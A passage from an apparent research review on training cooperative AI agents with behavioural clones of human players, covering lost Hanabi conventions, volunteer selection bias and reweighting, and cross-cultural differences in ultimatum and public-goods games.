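The plain clone predicted people's moves best but was by far the worst partner. The agent trained with a clone was a good partner, even though it predicted people's moves worse than guessing among 20 moves would (a loss of about 3). So a clone that can hardly finish a game may still be useful for training another agent.

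Another agent, trained with a clone of the entire archive, averaged 22.59, almost the same as the proxies scored when paired with themselves (22.76). This suggests that more data helps a lot, although the agent had an advantage because its practice partner was built from the same recordings as the proxies.

Playing a thousand games with the proxies reduces the role of luck in an agent's score, but it doesn't correct the proxies' own errors. If the proxies lack a convention that people use, every entrant has to play without it, and an agent that relies on it loses points for playing as people do.

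### Which conventions survive copying

Fukushima and Puphal developed a way to look for such missing conventions. Whenever someone plays a card in Hanabi, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only what the rules guarantee: the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The "convention gap" is

$$\Delta = \text{average predicted failure rate} - \text{actual failure rate}.$$

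Each colour has ten cards, three of which are 1s. Early in the game, when only a red 1 would fit, someone who plays a card knowing only that it is red has roughly a 70% chance of failing. If partners have agreed that a colour hint means "play this card", they rarely fail, so the gap between the expected and actual failure rates is large. A positive gap doesn't prove that there is a convention, since a partner who happens to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap like this. Fukushima and Puphal therefore compare players of known types.

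Off-belief learning trains agents in levels, which provide a useful scale for the gap. A level-1 agent learns to take hints only literally, and each later level can read more into them. The gap rises from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. It is 26.2 for people on hanab.live, even though level-5 agents score higher in the game, so the gap doesn't simply measure skill.

People and level-5 agents are about equally good at using a colour hint to identify a playable card. They differ much more in their use of indirect hints, where a hint about one card signals that the partner should play another. In the clearest case, a player receives a colour hint about one card and immediately plays a different card that they have no hint about. If the hint conveyed only its literal meaning, this play should fail 69.6% of the time, but people failed only 5.7% of the time. Level-5 agents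 rarely try it.

Fukushima and Puphal then trained two clones with the same network and about the same amount of data. One learned from 1,700 human games that Dizdarević and colleagues had released, and the other from games between level-5 agents. When each clone played with a copy of itself, the clone of human play scored zero in every game, and the clone of agent play scored zero in 97% of games. The researchers therefore paired each clone with a level-5 agent for 500 games and measured only the clone's plays.

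When the newest card had just received a colour hint, the clone of human play had a gap of 59.9 points, slightly above level 5's 56.8. In the rarer situations, its advantage disappeared:

| Situation | Share of plays in the released games | Gap for people in those games | Gap for their clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an indirect colour hint | 1.1% | 48.9 | −5.7 |
| After an indirect number hint | 0.8% | 39.9 | −8.1 |
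| Newest card, no hint about it | 1.1% | 37.2 | −32.0 |
| Older card, no hint about it | 0.7% | 35.3 | −17.6 |

The situations overlap, since a card without a direct hint is often the target of an indirect one. A negative gap means the clone failed more often than the literal probabilities predict. It had learned that people sometimes play cards they have no direct hint about, but apparently not when they do so.

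Fukushima and Puphal favour an explanation based on frequency. The 1,700 games contain roughly 40,000 plays. About 12,500 of these follow a colour hint to the played card, but only about 430 follow an indirect colour hint, and those are spread over many different hands. The training loss is an average over all recorded moves, so errors on the rare cases barely raise it. The clone of level-5 play supports this explanation, because it resembled its source more closely when trained on more games. The correlation between their gaps across situations rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000.

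The choice of partner may also explain the missing conventions. Level-5 agents hardly use indirect hints, so a hint from one of them about another card usually doesn't mean "play this one instead". A perfect copy of a human player might misread such a hint and fail just as the clone did. The colour convention survived, but the level-5 partner shares it. Fukushima and Puphal point out that the clone of level-5 play had a gap of +2.6 for unhinted newest cards with the same partner. This doesn't settle the question, because that clone had learned its partner's own conventions.

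An easier test could separate the explanations. Researchers could take human games that the clone hasn't seen, pick out the moments just after an indirect hint, and measure the probability the clone gives to the card the person played. This is the action-prediction test limited to those moments, and it doesn't depend on how a partner plays.

The study also does not show that the challenge's proxies have lost these conventions. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the proxies, which learned from far more data. If indirect colour hints are equally common in the full archive, its 101,096 two-player games contain about 25,000 plays that follow one, twice as many examples as the small clone had of the ordinary colour convention. Reinforcement learning could still have weakened the conventions afterwards.

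Scores alone probably wouldn't reveal that a proxy lacks a convention, particularly if its partner has other ways to communicate. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked eight of the level-5 agents' most important conventions one at a time, the drops in score added up to only 0.77 points, because the agents could often convey the same meaning in another way. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points.

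### When proxies and people agree on the best agent

A proxy is useful for ranking agents if the agents that do better with people also do better with the proxy, even if its play differs from theirs in other ways. Checking this requires studies that test the same agents with both people and the proxy.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven training methods, including a new one, in the five original Overcooked kitchens. The new method penalises practice partners for approaching certain states of the game, which forces them to find other ways to play. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of method and kitchen, without knowing which agent they were playing with. The new method came first in all five kitchens, both with people and with clones of Carroll and colleagues' recorded players.

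In Carroll and colleagues' original study, the agent trained with a clone did best overall with both the proxy and people. Zhang and colleagues' agent also came first with both, but the proxy result is an average over five kitchens, and the 73 people played in two of them.

In all three studies, the proxy and the people agreed on the overall winner. A random choice would have matched the people's winner about one time in seven in Kang and colleagues' comparison, so the agreement is some evidence that the proxies are useful. But the proxies in all three studies come from the same set of recordings. The winner was also the researchers' own method each time, and researchers may be less likely to publish a method that wins with a proxy and loses with people.

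The proxy is also more likely to identify the agent that works best with people when that agent is far ahead. Agents with similar scores could easily rank differently with people, as could agents whose differences depend on something the proxy lacks. In Hanabi, for instance, nobody has shown that people would also do better with off-belief learning than with the agent trained with a clone, which is less than two points behind on the challenge's leaderboard.

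A stricter comparison would cover every pair of agents. Seven agents make 21 pairs, and researchers could report how many of these come out in the same order with the proxy as with people in each kitchen, along with the uncertainty. They could also ask people about things that can't be measured with a proxy. Kang and colleagues' participants rated how well the team had coordinated, and Zhang and colleagues' participants rated how frustrating each agent was.

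## How the make-up of the sample shapes the copy

Nearly all the players in these experiments, apart from the hobbyists in game archives, accepted an invitation to take part. The recordings leave out people who ignored the invitation, so the clones and human proxies don't reflect how those people play. If volunteers cooperate more than other people do, their clones will too, and researchers will overestimate how well an agent or a rule works for the target population.

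### Are volunteers unusually cooperative?

The suspicion that volunteers are unusually cooperative comes from psychology. List (2026), in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term*, summarises older research in which volunteers were more educated and more sociable than other people, and had a greater need for approval. Somebody who gives up an hour to help a researcher may also be readier to help a partner. But economists usually pay participants according to their decisions, and Abeler and Nosenzo (2013), in *Self-selection into laboratory experiments*, point out that this could attract people who care mainly about money. So it isn't obvious in advance whether volunteers would cooperate more or less than other people.

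To measure selection bias, a researcher has to know how people who never volunteer behave. Cleave, Nikiforakis and Slonim (2010), in *Is There Selection Bias in Laboratory Experiments?*, did this by running games in economics tutorials at the University of Melbourne, which students had to attend to pass the course. Of the students they asked, 1,173 (98%) took part. Some of them played a trust game. The first player has $20 and sends $0, $10 or $20 to the second. The researchers triple that amount, and the second player decides how much to give back. Each student made decisions for both roles.

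Separately, the students could tick a box if they were interested in future experiments. About three months later, the researchers emailed those who had ticked it, and in October they invited the registered students to the laboratory. Of all the students, 74% ticked the box, 24% registered and 12% turned up.

| | Students who came to the laboratory | All students who played | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
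| Average amount sent | $6.13 | $8.13 | 0.02 |
| Average share returned | 22.8% | 25.9% | 0.19 |

Cleave and colleagues treat the share returned as the cleaner measure of generosity, because the amount sent also depends on how a person feels about risk and what they expect to get back. They accurately report finding no selection on social preferences, but their test was not very precise. Only 67 of the students who came to the laboratory had answered both questions about returning money, and the reported figures are compatible with volunteers returning anything from about 8 percentage points less than the whole class to 1.5 points more. In Koster and colleagues' shared-pool game, a shortfall of 5 points cut the players' total income by more than half. The two games measure returns differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a bias too small for Cleave and colleagues to detect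 could still matter.

*Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?* (Falk, Meier and Zehnder, 2011) used far more data. Every student at the University of Zurich has to decide each semester whether to give to two charitable funds, one that supports foreign students and one that makes free loans to students in need. The possible totals are 0, 5, 7 or 12 Swiss francs. The study matched the first such decision of 16,666 students with the records of the university's economics laboratory. About 11% of the students had taken part in at least one experiment. These students had given 8.45 francs on average, and the rest 8.39. The sample was large enough to estimate the relationship precisely, and a student who gave one standard deviation more was at most about 0.6 percentage points more likely to take part.

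This rules out much selection on donations, but donations are an imperfect guide to how people play. Some of these students had also played a laboratory game in which they divided money with another person, and the correlation between their average donation and the share they gave away was 0.29. Two groups could therefore donate the same amount and still play differently. Participants also differed from other students in ways unrelated to generosity. For example, 18% of them studied medicine, compared with 7% of non-participants.

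In a second study, Falk and colleagues compared 295 people from the student pool with 1,001 from a representative sample of Zurich's residents, using a similar trust game and the same recruitment procedure for both. The two groups sent almost the same amount, but students returned 15% less. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for characteristics such as age, marriage and political views. Both groups were volunteers, so the comparison shows the effect of recruiting from a different population but not the effect of people declining to take part.

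Abeler and Nosenzo tried to change who volunteers. They emailed one of three invitations to 5,725 first-year students at the University of Nottingham. When the email mentioned both payment and the value of helping research, 13.8% signed up. When it mentioned only payment, 14.6% did, and when it mentioned only helping research, 5.0% did. The researchers then invited the volunteers to the laboratory and measured how cooperative they were and how much they wanted to please the experimenter. They found no significant differences between the three groups.

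Most students join these experiments for the money, and appealing to their kindness does not seem to attract kinder ones. The study has no measurements for the 85% or more who never signed up, so it can't show directly whether volunteers resemble them. Abeler and Nosenzo also note that if people volunteered out of kindness but still behaved no differently from others in laboratory games, the games would be poor measures of kindness. They regard their result as evidence against this possibility, because students don't seem to sign up out of kindness.

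The strongest evidence of selection concerns other traits. In *Opting-in* (2013), Slonim, Wang and colleagues collected survey and experimental data from a typical recruitment population, then invited the same people to the laboratory. Those who came were unrepresentative on almost every characteristic the researchers had predicted. They had lower incomes, for example. According to List, they also had more leisure time, were more interested in the tasks and did more volunteer work. List adds that social and risk preferences differed little from the population's where researchers could compare them.

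These studies don't support the idea that paid volunteers are unusually generous. The clearest differences were that the Melbourne volunteers sent less than their classmates and the Zurich students returned less than other residents. For a game like Overcooked, generosity may matter less than the traits Slonim and colleagues identified, such as having time to spare and an interest in such tasks. People with those traits have probably played more games, so a clone of them may be quicker than the people an agent will meet. The Melbourne, Zurich and Nottingham studies also examined students who came to a laboratory, whereas most recorded Overcooked players came from crowdwork sites, where people choose among many paid tasks.

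### Why a weak link can matter when few people sign up

Write $Y$ for how much a person gives, and let $P$ be 1 for people who sign up and 0 for everyone else. The difference between the volunteers' average and the population's average is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid P=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P, Y)}{\mathbb{E}[P]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[P]$ is the share of people who sign up. List uses this identity mainly for the effects of treatments. He argues that economists apply a double standard, because they would reject a study that let people choose their own treatment but accept one that let people choose whether to enter the sample, although the same formula describes both biases.

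If giving and willingness to sign up follow bell curves, the difference becomes

$$\rho\,\sigma\,\lambda(p), \qquad \lambda(p) = \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}{p}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between giving and willingness to sign up, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of giving, and $p$ is the sign-up rate. The function $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point with a proportion $p$ of the area under the curve to its left. When half the people sign up, $\lambda$ is 0.80. At Melbourne's 12%, it is 1.67, so the same correlation produces a bias about twice as large.

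The Melbourne figures imply that signing up had a correlation of roughly −0.1 with the share returned and −0.16 with the amount sent. In his calibration, List assumes a correlation of 0.3 between signing up and benefiting from a treatment, which he calls modest. For generosity among students, 0.3 looks too high. But even with a correlation of −0.16, the volunteers sent about 25% less on average than the class.

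The invitation can affect who signs up. According to List, a vague advertisement for "a decision-making study" has an accidental advantage, because people can't select themselves by how much they expect to gain from a treatment they know nothing about. This doesn't help if generous people are more likely, or less likely, than others to volunteer for any study. An invitation that mentions sharing could make self-selection worse. List cites a 2012 experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber in which people could avoid a situation where they might share, and sharing fell sharply among those who avoided it.

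Volunteers are the right people to record when the agent's users will also have to opt in under similar conditions, because both groups are then selected in the same way and the bias disappears. An agent meant for players on hanab.live can learn from players there, however much they differ from the public. People who like online games are a poor sample for a kitchen robot in a care home, because the residents don't choose the robot.

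### How much an unbalanced sample shifts the average

Researchers can calculate part of the bias if they know which subgroups are over-represented. Let $s_g$ be subgroup $g$'s share of the sample, $q_g$ its share of the target population, and $m_g$ its average behaviour. The composition bias is

$$\sum_g (s_g - q_g)\,m_g.$$

With two subgroups, this is the formula used earlier for quick and slow players. A subgroup causes a large bias only if both its share is wrong and its behaviour is unusual. For example, a sample with twice the population's share of left-handed people causes no bias if left-handed people cook like everybody else.

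The formula also applies to comparisons between two samples. In the onion-sharing kitchen, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14, but women made up 77.9% of the White sample and only 51.8% of the Latino one. In an appendix, Oliveira and colleagues report that men were "about 10% more" altruistic than women in Round 1. They don't explain whether this means 10% of the women's average or 0.10 onions per soup. Suppose, as an illustration, that it means 0.10 onions, and write $m$ for the White women's average. Compared with a White sample that had the Latino sample's gender mix, the actual White average is off by

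$$(0.779 - 0.518)\,m + (0.221 - 0.482)(m + 0.10) \approx -0.026.$$

If the groups had the same gender mix, the White average would be about 0.166 instead of 0.14, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 0.10 to about 0.074. The calculation doesn't require the women's average, because it cancels out.

Roughly a quarter of the gap would then come from who signed up within each group. That share depends heavily on how much more men are assumed to give than women. If men gave only 10% more than the women's average, the gap would stay above 0.09. Oliveira and colleagues also describe the gender effect as twice the size of the group effect, and if that meant 0.20 onions, the gap would fall to about 0.048. The difference between the groups remained significant when they controlled for age, gender and political orientation, so the calculation is no reason to think that gender alone explains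 it.

The researchers adjusted for gender in the statistical comparison, but not when they trained the reward networks. Some of the difference between the two groups' learned weights may therefore reflect how many men were in each sample.

For a clone, $s_g$ should be the subgroup's share of the training data, which can differ from its share of the people. In the onion-sharing kitchen, fast players supplied more traces than slow ones. The gap can be much larger in a hobby archive. If 20% of the players play ten times as many games as everyone else, they provide 71% of the recordings. A researcher who counts accounts may think the sample is balanced even though most of the clone's training data comes from a fifth of the players.

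### Reweighting and the traits nobody recorded

The usual correction is to give each person a weight, $w_g = q_g / s_g$, so that under-represented subgroups count for more. In behavioural cloning, the weight multiplies the penalty for each recorded action:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i w_{g(i)} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_i w_{g(i)}}.$$

Suppose the target population is half male and half female, and a researcher wants to use the White sample. Each woman gets a weight of 0.64 and each man 2.26. The 42 men now count for as much as the 148 women, so each man's habits have more influence on the clone. For estimating an average, this makes the sample less precise. Its effective size is

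$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_g q_g^2/s_g} = \frac{190}{1.45} \approx 131.$$

Adjusting for age, country and gaming experience together would divide the sample into many small cells, and some weights would become very large. Weighting cannot correct for an empty cell, so no formula can make a sample of people under 40 represent care home residents.

Reweighting also works only if the volunteers in each subgroup behave like the rest of that subgroup. Let $v_g$ be the average behaviour of the volunteers in subgroup $g$, and $m_g$ the average for everyone in it. The total bias then splits into two parts:

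$$\underbrace{\sum_g (s_g - q_g)\,m_g}_{\text{wrong mix of subgroups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g s_g\,(v_g - m_g)}_{\text{unusual people within subgroups}}.$$

Weighting can remove the first part, but not the difference between $v_g$ and $m_g$ in the second. That difference depends on traits the researcher didn't record, such as patience or how much someone enjoys games.

In the Melbourne study, Cleave and colleagues ran the trust game and also asked some students to choose between lotteries with different levels of risk. The women who came to the laboratory were less risk averse than women in the class as a whole, and the men who came were more risk averse than other men, so the difference between the sexes was smaller among the volunteers than in the class. A researcher could give the laboratory sample the correct numbers of men and women and still underestimate how much they differ in risk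 aversion.

Correcting one bias sometimes increases the total error, because that bias had been offsetting another. Suppose a population has equal numbers of men and women, and men share 0.30 onions per soup while women share 0.20, for an average of 0.25. The sample is 78% female, which lowers its average, but the women who volunteered share 0.23, which raises it. The men who volunteered are typical. The sample average is then about 0.245, and reweighting the sample to equal numbers of men and women moves it to 0.265, further from the population average.

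| | Average onions shared per soup |
|---|---|
| Target population | 0.250 |
| Sample as recorded | 0.245 |
| Sample reweighted by gender | 0.265 |

The reweighted sample has the right gender mix but a larger error. This is not a reason to avoid reweighting, because biases don't usually cancel out as they did in the original sample. But a sample can match the population on gender and age and still be unrepresentative in other ways.

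List would rather prevent selection bias than correct it afterwards. He recommends natural field experiments, in which people do what they would do anyway and don't know they are in an experiment. Logs from a game site come close to this if the agent will play on the same site. Where such a study isn't possible, he asks researchers to publish a table about selection, look for factors that change who participates, and report how sensitive their conclusions are to the bias.

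Pay is one factor researchers control. They could randomly offer some people $5 and others $20, then check whether the larger offer brings in people who play differently. If the people who need $20 to show up are less generous, those who stay away even at $20 may be less generous still. Zhong, Deck and Henderson (2024), in *Do participation rates vary with participation payments in laboratory experiments?*, started with a similar plan to use variation in participation rates to control for selection bias. The method works only if the payment substantially changes how many people come.

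Many of the datasets used to train clones include no demographic data, so a later researcher cannot calculate weights even if they know the exact make-up of the target population.

### Players who react to their group

Reweighting individuals has another limit in group games, because each recorded player was reacting to the other people in the sample. Some players are conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as the others do. If they make up a share $c$ of the players and the researcher forms groups of four at random, the probability that a group consists only of conditional cooperators is $c^4$. This is 41% when $c$ is 80% and 13% when $c$ is 60%, so a moderate difference in who signs up makes such groups about three times as common.

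Suppose 80% of the sample are conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of the target population. Everyone else is a free rider, who returns 20% of each offer whatever happens. A conditional cooperator returns 80% if the other three members of the group are also conditional cooperators, and 50% otherwise. A conditional cooperator meets three others of the same kind 51% of the time in the sample ($0.8^3$) and 22% of the time in the target population ($0.6^3$).

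To correct the mix, the researcher gives each conditional cooperator a weight of 0.75 and each free rider a weight of 2. The results are as follows:

| | Average return by conditional cooperators | Average return by all players |
|---|---|---|
| Sample as recorded | 65% | 56% |
| Sample after reweighting | 65% | 47% |
| Target population | 56% | 42% |

Reweighting corrects the proportion of conditional cooperators but not their behaviour. They still return 65%, because the recordings come from mostly cooperative groups. The correction therefore removes only about 9 of the 14 points of bias. The example also makes reweighting look more effective than it would usually be, because it assumes that the researcher knows each player's type.

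A researcher could weight whole groups instead. If a group contains $k$ conditional cooperators, its weight is

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.8}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\right)^{4-k}.$$

In this example, that gives the correct average because it makes each kind of group as common as it would be in the target population, but it also gives the rarest groups large weights. A group of four free riders gets a weight of 16, but only one group in 625 would have that make-up, so a study with 160 groups would probably contain none.

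A good clone can do better than either kind of weighting. If it has learned how conditional cooperators respond to free riders, the researcher can simulate groups in which 60% of the players are conditional cooperators. The clones react to their new group-mates, so their returns should fall as real people's would. The clone must distinguish between types of player and use the history of the game, like the ones described in the section on copying players' actions. It also needs enough recordings of mixed groups, but a very cooperative sample has the fewest recordings of groups where cooperation broke down.

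Pairing every participant with the same scripted bot, as in Round 1 of the onion-sharing experiment, avoids the problem, but the recordings don't show how a group of people would settle into a pattern of play with each other.

### Why one model for everyone fits minorities worst

Even a sample that represents the population perfectly can produce a clone that plays like the majority. Take a ring-shaped kitchen where 80% of people walk clockwise nine times out of ten, and the other 20% walk clockwise only one time in ten. If the clone can't tell the two groups apart, its loss is lowest when it walks clockwise with probability

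$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

The clone's behavior is 0.16 away from the majority's and 0.64 away from the minority's. In general, if two groups differ by $d$ and the minority's share is $s$, the clone's error is $s\,d$ for the majority and $(1-s)\,d$ for the minority, so its error for the minority grows as the minority's share shrinks.

The difference is even bigger in cross-entropy. Compared with a separate clone for each group, the shared clone adds 0.08 per decision to the majority's loss and 0.92 to the minority's. The average over all the recordings, about 0.25, hides the fact that the clone predicts most people well and a fifth of them very badly. Reporting the loss for each group would reveal this, if the dataset records which group each person belongs to.

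Giving the clone the history of the game helps, because the minority's style becomes visible after a few moves. But only a fifth of the training data comes from the minority, so the clone still learns the minority's habits less precisely. Fukushima and Puphal's small Hanabi clone seemed to lose rare conventions, perhaps for the same reason.

An agent that trains with the clone can treat the minority worse than the clone does. The clone averages the two groups according to their size, but an agent that maximises its average score may not adapt to the smaller group at all. Suppose the agent has no memory and scores a point whenever it walks the same way round as its partner. The clone walks clockwise 74% of the time, so the agent scores most by always walking clockwise. It then matches the majority in 90% of cases and the minority in 10%. It would do the same even if the minority were 45% of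 the population, because clockwise would still be slightly more common overall (54%).

Reweighting the sample to match the population doesn't prevent this, because the sample in this example already matched. An agent with memory can adapt once it sees which way its partner walks. But if it keeps starting clockwise, people in the minority will usually bump into it in every new game before it adapts.

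## Whether learned norms hold in other populations and settings

An agent that has learned to walk clockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen could do well with strangers in one town and keep bumping into people in the next. So when researchers claim that what an agent learned "transfers", it matters which kind of transfer they tested:

- **To new people from the same pool.** Several agents have passed this test. Carroll and colleagues' clone-trained agent did well with new Mechanical Turk workers, and Koster and colleagues' rules raised incomes in new groups, though all the players were from the UK and the USA.
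- **To another population.** None of the clone-trained agents discussed so far has clearly passed. Nobody trained one on games from one population and then tested it on people chosen because their norms might differ.
- **To another task, or to life outside the game.** The evidence here is thin. Oliveira and colleagues applied their learned rewards to new kitchens and to a donation game, but no people played either for comparison. Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, has passed some tests on new tasks, though few of them involve cooperation.

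The lack of tests in other populations would matter little if people cooperated in much the same way everywhere. Economists and anthropologists have studied whether they do, using games simple enough to play almost anywhere.

### Ultimatum games in fifteen small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. The average offer among university students is typically 40% to 45%, and they reject offers of 20% about half the time.

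Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, took the game to fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries, including foragers, herders and slash-and-burn farmers. In all, 564 pairs played once each, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Quichua to 57% among the Lamalera, who hunt collectively. Responders differed at least as much:

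| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

Suppose an agent learns to make offers by playing with clones of students. If the clones reject half of all 20% offers and accept every 40% offer, the low offer earns the agent 40% of the money on average and the higher one earns it 60%, so it will learn to offer 40%. The Tsimane accepted every offer, so with them the agent would give up money without reducing its risk of rejection. The Au and Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it, so raising the offer would do little to reduce that risk with them.

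Two groups can also have similar averages but play differently. In a one-shot public goods game, where each player decides how much to leave in or put into a group fund, students at the University of Michigan contributed 43% on average and the Tsimane 54%. But 59% of the students gave everything or nothing, compared with fewer than 7% of the Tsimane. The students withdrew money from a common fund while the Tsimane paid into one, which may explain part of the difference. The Machiguenga played the same version as the students, with the same experimenters, and contributed 22% on average, with nobody giving everything.

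Reweighting a sample by age and sex would probably not correct for differences like these. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues found that individual traits such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently explain how people played. Societies that traded more in markets, and those where people gained more from cooperating in daily life, tended to be more generous in the games. Even a single society can be too coarse a category, since Hadza in a large camp offered 40% on average and those in small camps offered 27%.

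Some of the range is probably due to chance, because several samples were tiny. Only ten pairs played among the Kazakhs and ten among the Torguuds. The researchers also adapted their instructions to local conditions. In eight of the societies they described the money as allocated to the pair, which may have made proposers feel less entitled to keep most of it.

### Punishment in sixteen cities

A clone has to reproduce how people respond to each other over many rounds, which a one-shot game can't measure. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a repeated game played by 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities. The students were similar in age, mostly from middle- or upper-middle-class families, and usually strangers to each other.

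They played in fixed groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a group project. A player who contributed $c_i$ earned

$$20 - c_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j.$$

Each player earns 20 tokens if everyone keeps theirs and 32 if everyone contributes everything, but any one player can always earn more by keeping their own. Groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which players could punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the person punished, who didn't learn who had done it.

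| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat contributed about twice as much as those in Melbourne in the game without punishment, but much less in the game with it. A researcher who had recorded only the first game could not have predicted this reversal.

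The cities differed only slightly in how harshly people punished free riders. They differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, where a player punishes someone who contributed at least as much as they did. In some cities this was rare, and in others people punished generous players as harshly as free riders. It was least common in Boston and most common in Muscat, followed by Athens. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation of −0.90).

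Revenge seems to be one cause of antisocial punishment. Players who were punished in one round spent more on punishing high contributors in the next, perhaps because they suspected the high contributors of having punished them. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in those where more people excused things like tax evasion and fare dodging. These are correlations across sixteen groups of students, so they can't establish that a country's institutions caused the behaviour.

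### Taking a clone from Boston to Athens

Suppose a researcher trains clones on the Boston games and uses them to predict what students in Athens will do. Players can contribute up to 20 tokens, and the clones would overestimate the average contribution by about 3 tokens in games without punishment and by more than 12 in games with it.

Using the Boston clones to decide whether to allow punishment in Athens would also lead to the wrong choice. If the average contribution is $\bar c$, the average player earns $20 + 0.6\,\bar c$ tokens before any punishment costs. The clones would predict that allowing punishment raises these earnings from 25.6 to 30.8 tokens. In Athens, earnings fell from 23.8 to 23.4 tokens, and every token spent on punishment cost the group another 4 (1 for the punisher and 3 for the person punished).

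An agent trained with the Boston clones would learn that contributing everything is safe and that punishing free riders makes them contribute more. In Athens, other players might punish the agent for its generosity, and a free rider it punished might retaliate instead of contributing. After being punished, low contributors gave significantly more in eleven of the sixteen cities but not in the other five. The clones would be poor guides to all this because the Boston recordings contain few cases of generous players being punished.

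A clone that uses the history of the game could adapt to some extent without knowing which city it is in. Herrmann and colleagues predicted each group's average contribution in rounds 2 to 10 from its first-round contributions and from how much its members punished free riders and contributors. These accounted for 60% of the variation between groups, and adding the city raised the figure only to 67%. Most of what distinguishes an Athens group therefore shows in its members' behavior. But the calculation uses punishment from the same rounds that it predicts, and a clone halfway through a game would have seen only some of that punishment.

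### The WEIRD argument and the evidence for similarity

*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) argues that behavioural scientists generalise from a very unusual part of humanity. It cites an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. A randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly chosen person from outside the West. Computing research also focuses mostly on Western populations. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) cites surveys in which this was true of 73% of papers at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and 84% at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing.

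Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan accept that people everywhere probably share a great deal. They suggest that generalising from a narrow sample is reasonable if there is good evidence that populations vary little in the behaviour, or if the sample comes from near the middle of the human range. They argue that WEIRD participants are often not near the middle, even in basic perception. For example, societies differ in how strongly people experience the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make their lengths look unequal.

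Whether WEIRD players cooperate unusually much or little depends on the game. Players in Boston contributed the most when punishment was possible, but without it they ranked in the upper half and players in Melbourne contributed the least. The Michigan students ranked in the lower half of the groups that played the public goods game. So a designer can't apply a general correction to an agent that imitates WEIRD players, such as making it a bit less generous.

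Larger comparisons have found much less variation between countries. *Cross-cultural variation in cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022) combined 1,506 studies of social dilemmas among strangers in 70 societies. After accounting for differences in how researchers designed the games, it found very little variation in average cooperation between societies, and grouping them by culture explained none of it. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. People cooperated more with partners from their own country than with foreigners, to a similar degree across the nations.

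These results are hard to square with a simple claim that cultures differ greatly in how cooperative they are, but they conflict less with the sixteen-city study than they seem to. The cities in that study were also more alike in the simpler game. Their average contributions spanned a range of 6.6 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. People in modern societies may start out about equally willing to cooperate with strangers but react differently to being punished. An average over many studies would hide these different reactions, which a clone needs to get right if it will play for many rounds. The meta-analysis also has little bearing on the small-scale societies, where participants were not students or online workers.

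### The same game under another name

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, accept that researchers need broader samples but offer another explanation for the differences. In economic games, researchers give people free money and ask them to share it with somebody they know nothing about. This rarely happens in real life, so participants have to guess whose money it is and what they owe the other person. The Lamalera, who hunt together, may see the money as belonging to both players, whereas the Machiguenga, who farm alone, may see it as their own. Both groups could have the same sense of fairness and apply it to what they see as different situations.

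(They describe the Tsimane as making very low offers as well, but the Tsimane average was 37%, not far below that of students.)

An experiment among Maasai men in Kenya shows how much a game's description can matter within one population. Cronk (2007), in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, ran 50 trust games similar to those in Cleave and colleagues' study. He introduced half of them with the sentence "This is an osotua game." *Osotua*, literally "umbilical cord", is the Maasai term for a gift relationship based on need, respect and restraint.

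A word for a close bond led first players to send less and expect less in return, and second players to return less. Cronk's explanation is that the word led the men to treat the transfer as an obligation, where restraint is a form of respect, instead of treating it more like an investment.

Differences in how games are introduced can mislead anybody who compares clones. Suppose a researcher trains one clone on Maasai games introduced as *osotua* and another on American games introduced without any description. The Maasai clone might send less money, and the researcher could conclude that Maasai men are less trusting, even though part of the difference came from the sentence introducing the game. Translating instructions can accidentally have the same effect if the translation of a neutral word suggests charity or a loan.

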